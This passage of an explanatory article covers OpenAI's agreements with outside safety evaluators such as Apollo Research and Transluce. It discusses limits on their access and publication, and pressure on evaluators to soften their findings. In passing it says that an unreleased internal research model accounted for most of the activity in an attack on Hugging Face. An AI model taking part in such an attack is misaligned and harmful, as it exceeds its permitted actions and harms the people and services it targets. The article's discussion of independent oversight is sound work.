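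Critics told NPR that this falls far short of Altman's promise (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained that only two of the four organisations seem free to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. Tomek Korbak, whom OpenAI fired after he worked with the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack, called the promise "an awkward overpromise". OpenAI answered that no standards exist yet for this kind of evaluation and that it expects to deepen the relationships. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the agreements because OpenAI made them voluntarily, but agrees that they don't fulfil the promise.

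The limits on publication may matter more than the limits on access. OpenAI can ask Apollo Research to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo Research can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or the evaluators can establish it independently. Apollo Research and Transluce are allowed to tell the public how such restrictions affected their conclusions, which makes it harder to hide a bad result.

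Transluce also can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Some secrecy about unreleased products is reasonable, but an unreleased research model accounted for most of the activity in the Hugging Face attack. If Transluce found a serious fault in a similar model, it could tell the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but not the public.

Evaluators who depend on a company's invitation also have a reason to soften their criticism. Singh notes that METR stood by its conclusions about the attack but acknowledged that worry about future invitations had influenced its drafting and redactions. A legal right of access would reduce that pressure. Illinois now requires large developers to retain an independent auditor every year to check whether they comply with its AI safety law, although the developer still chooses the auditor.
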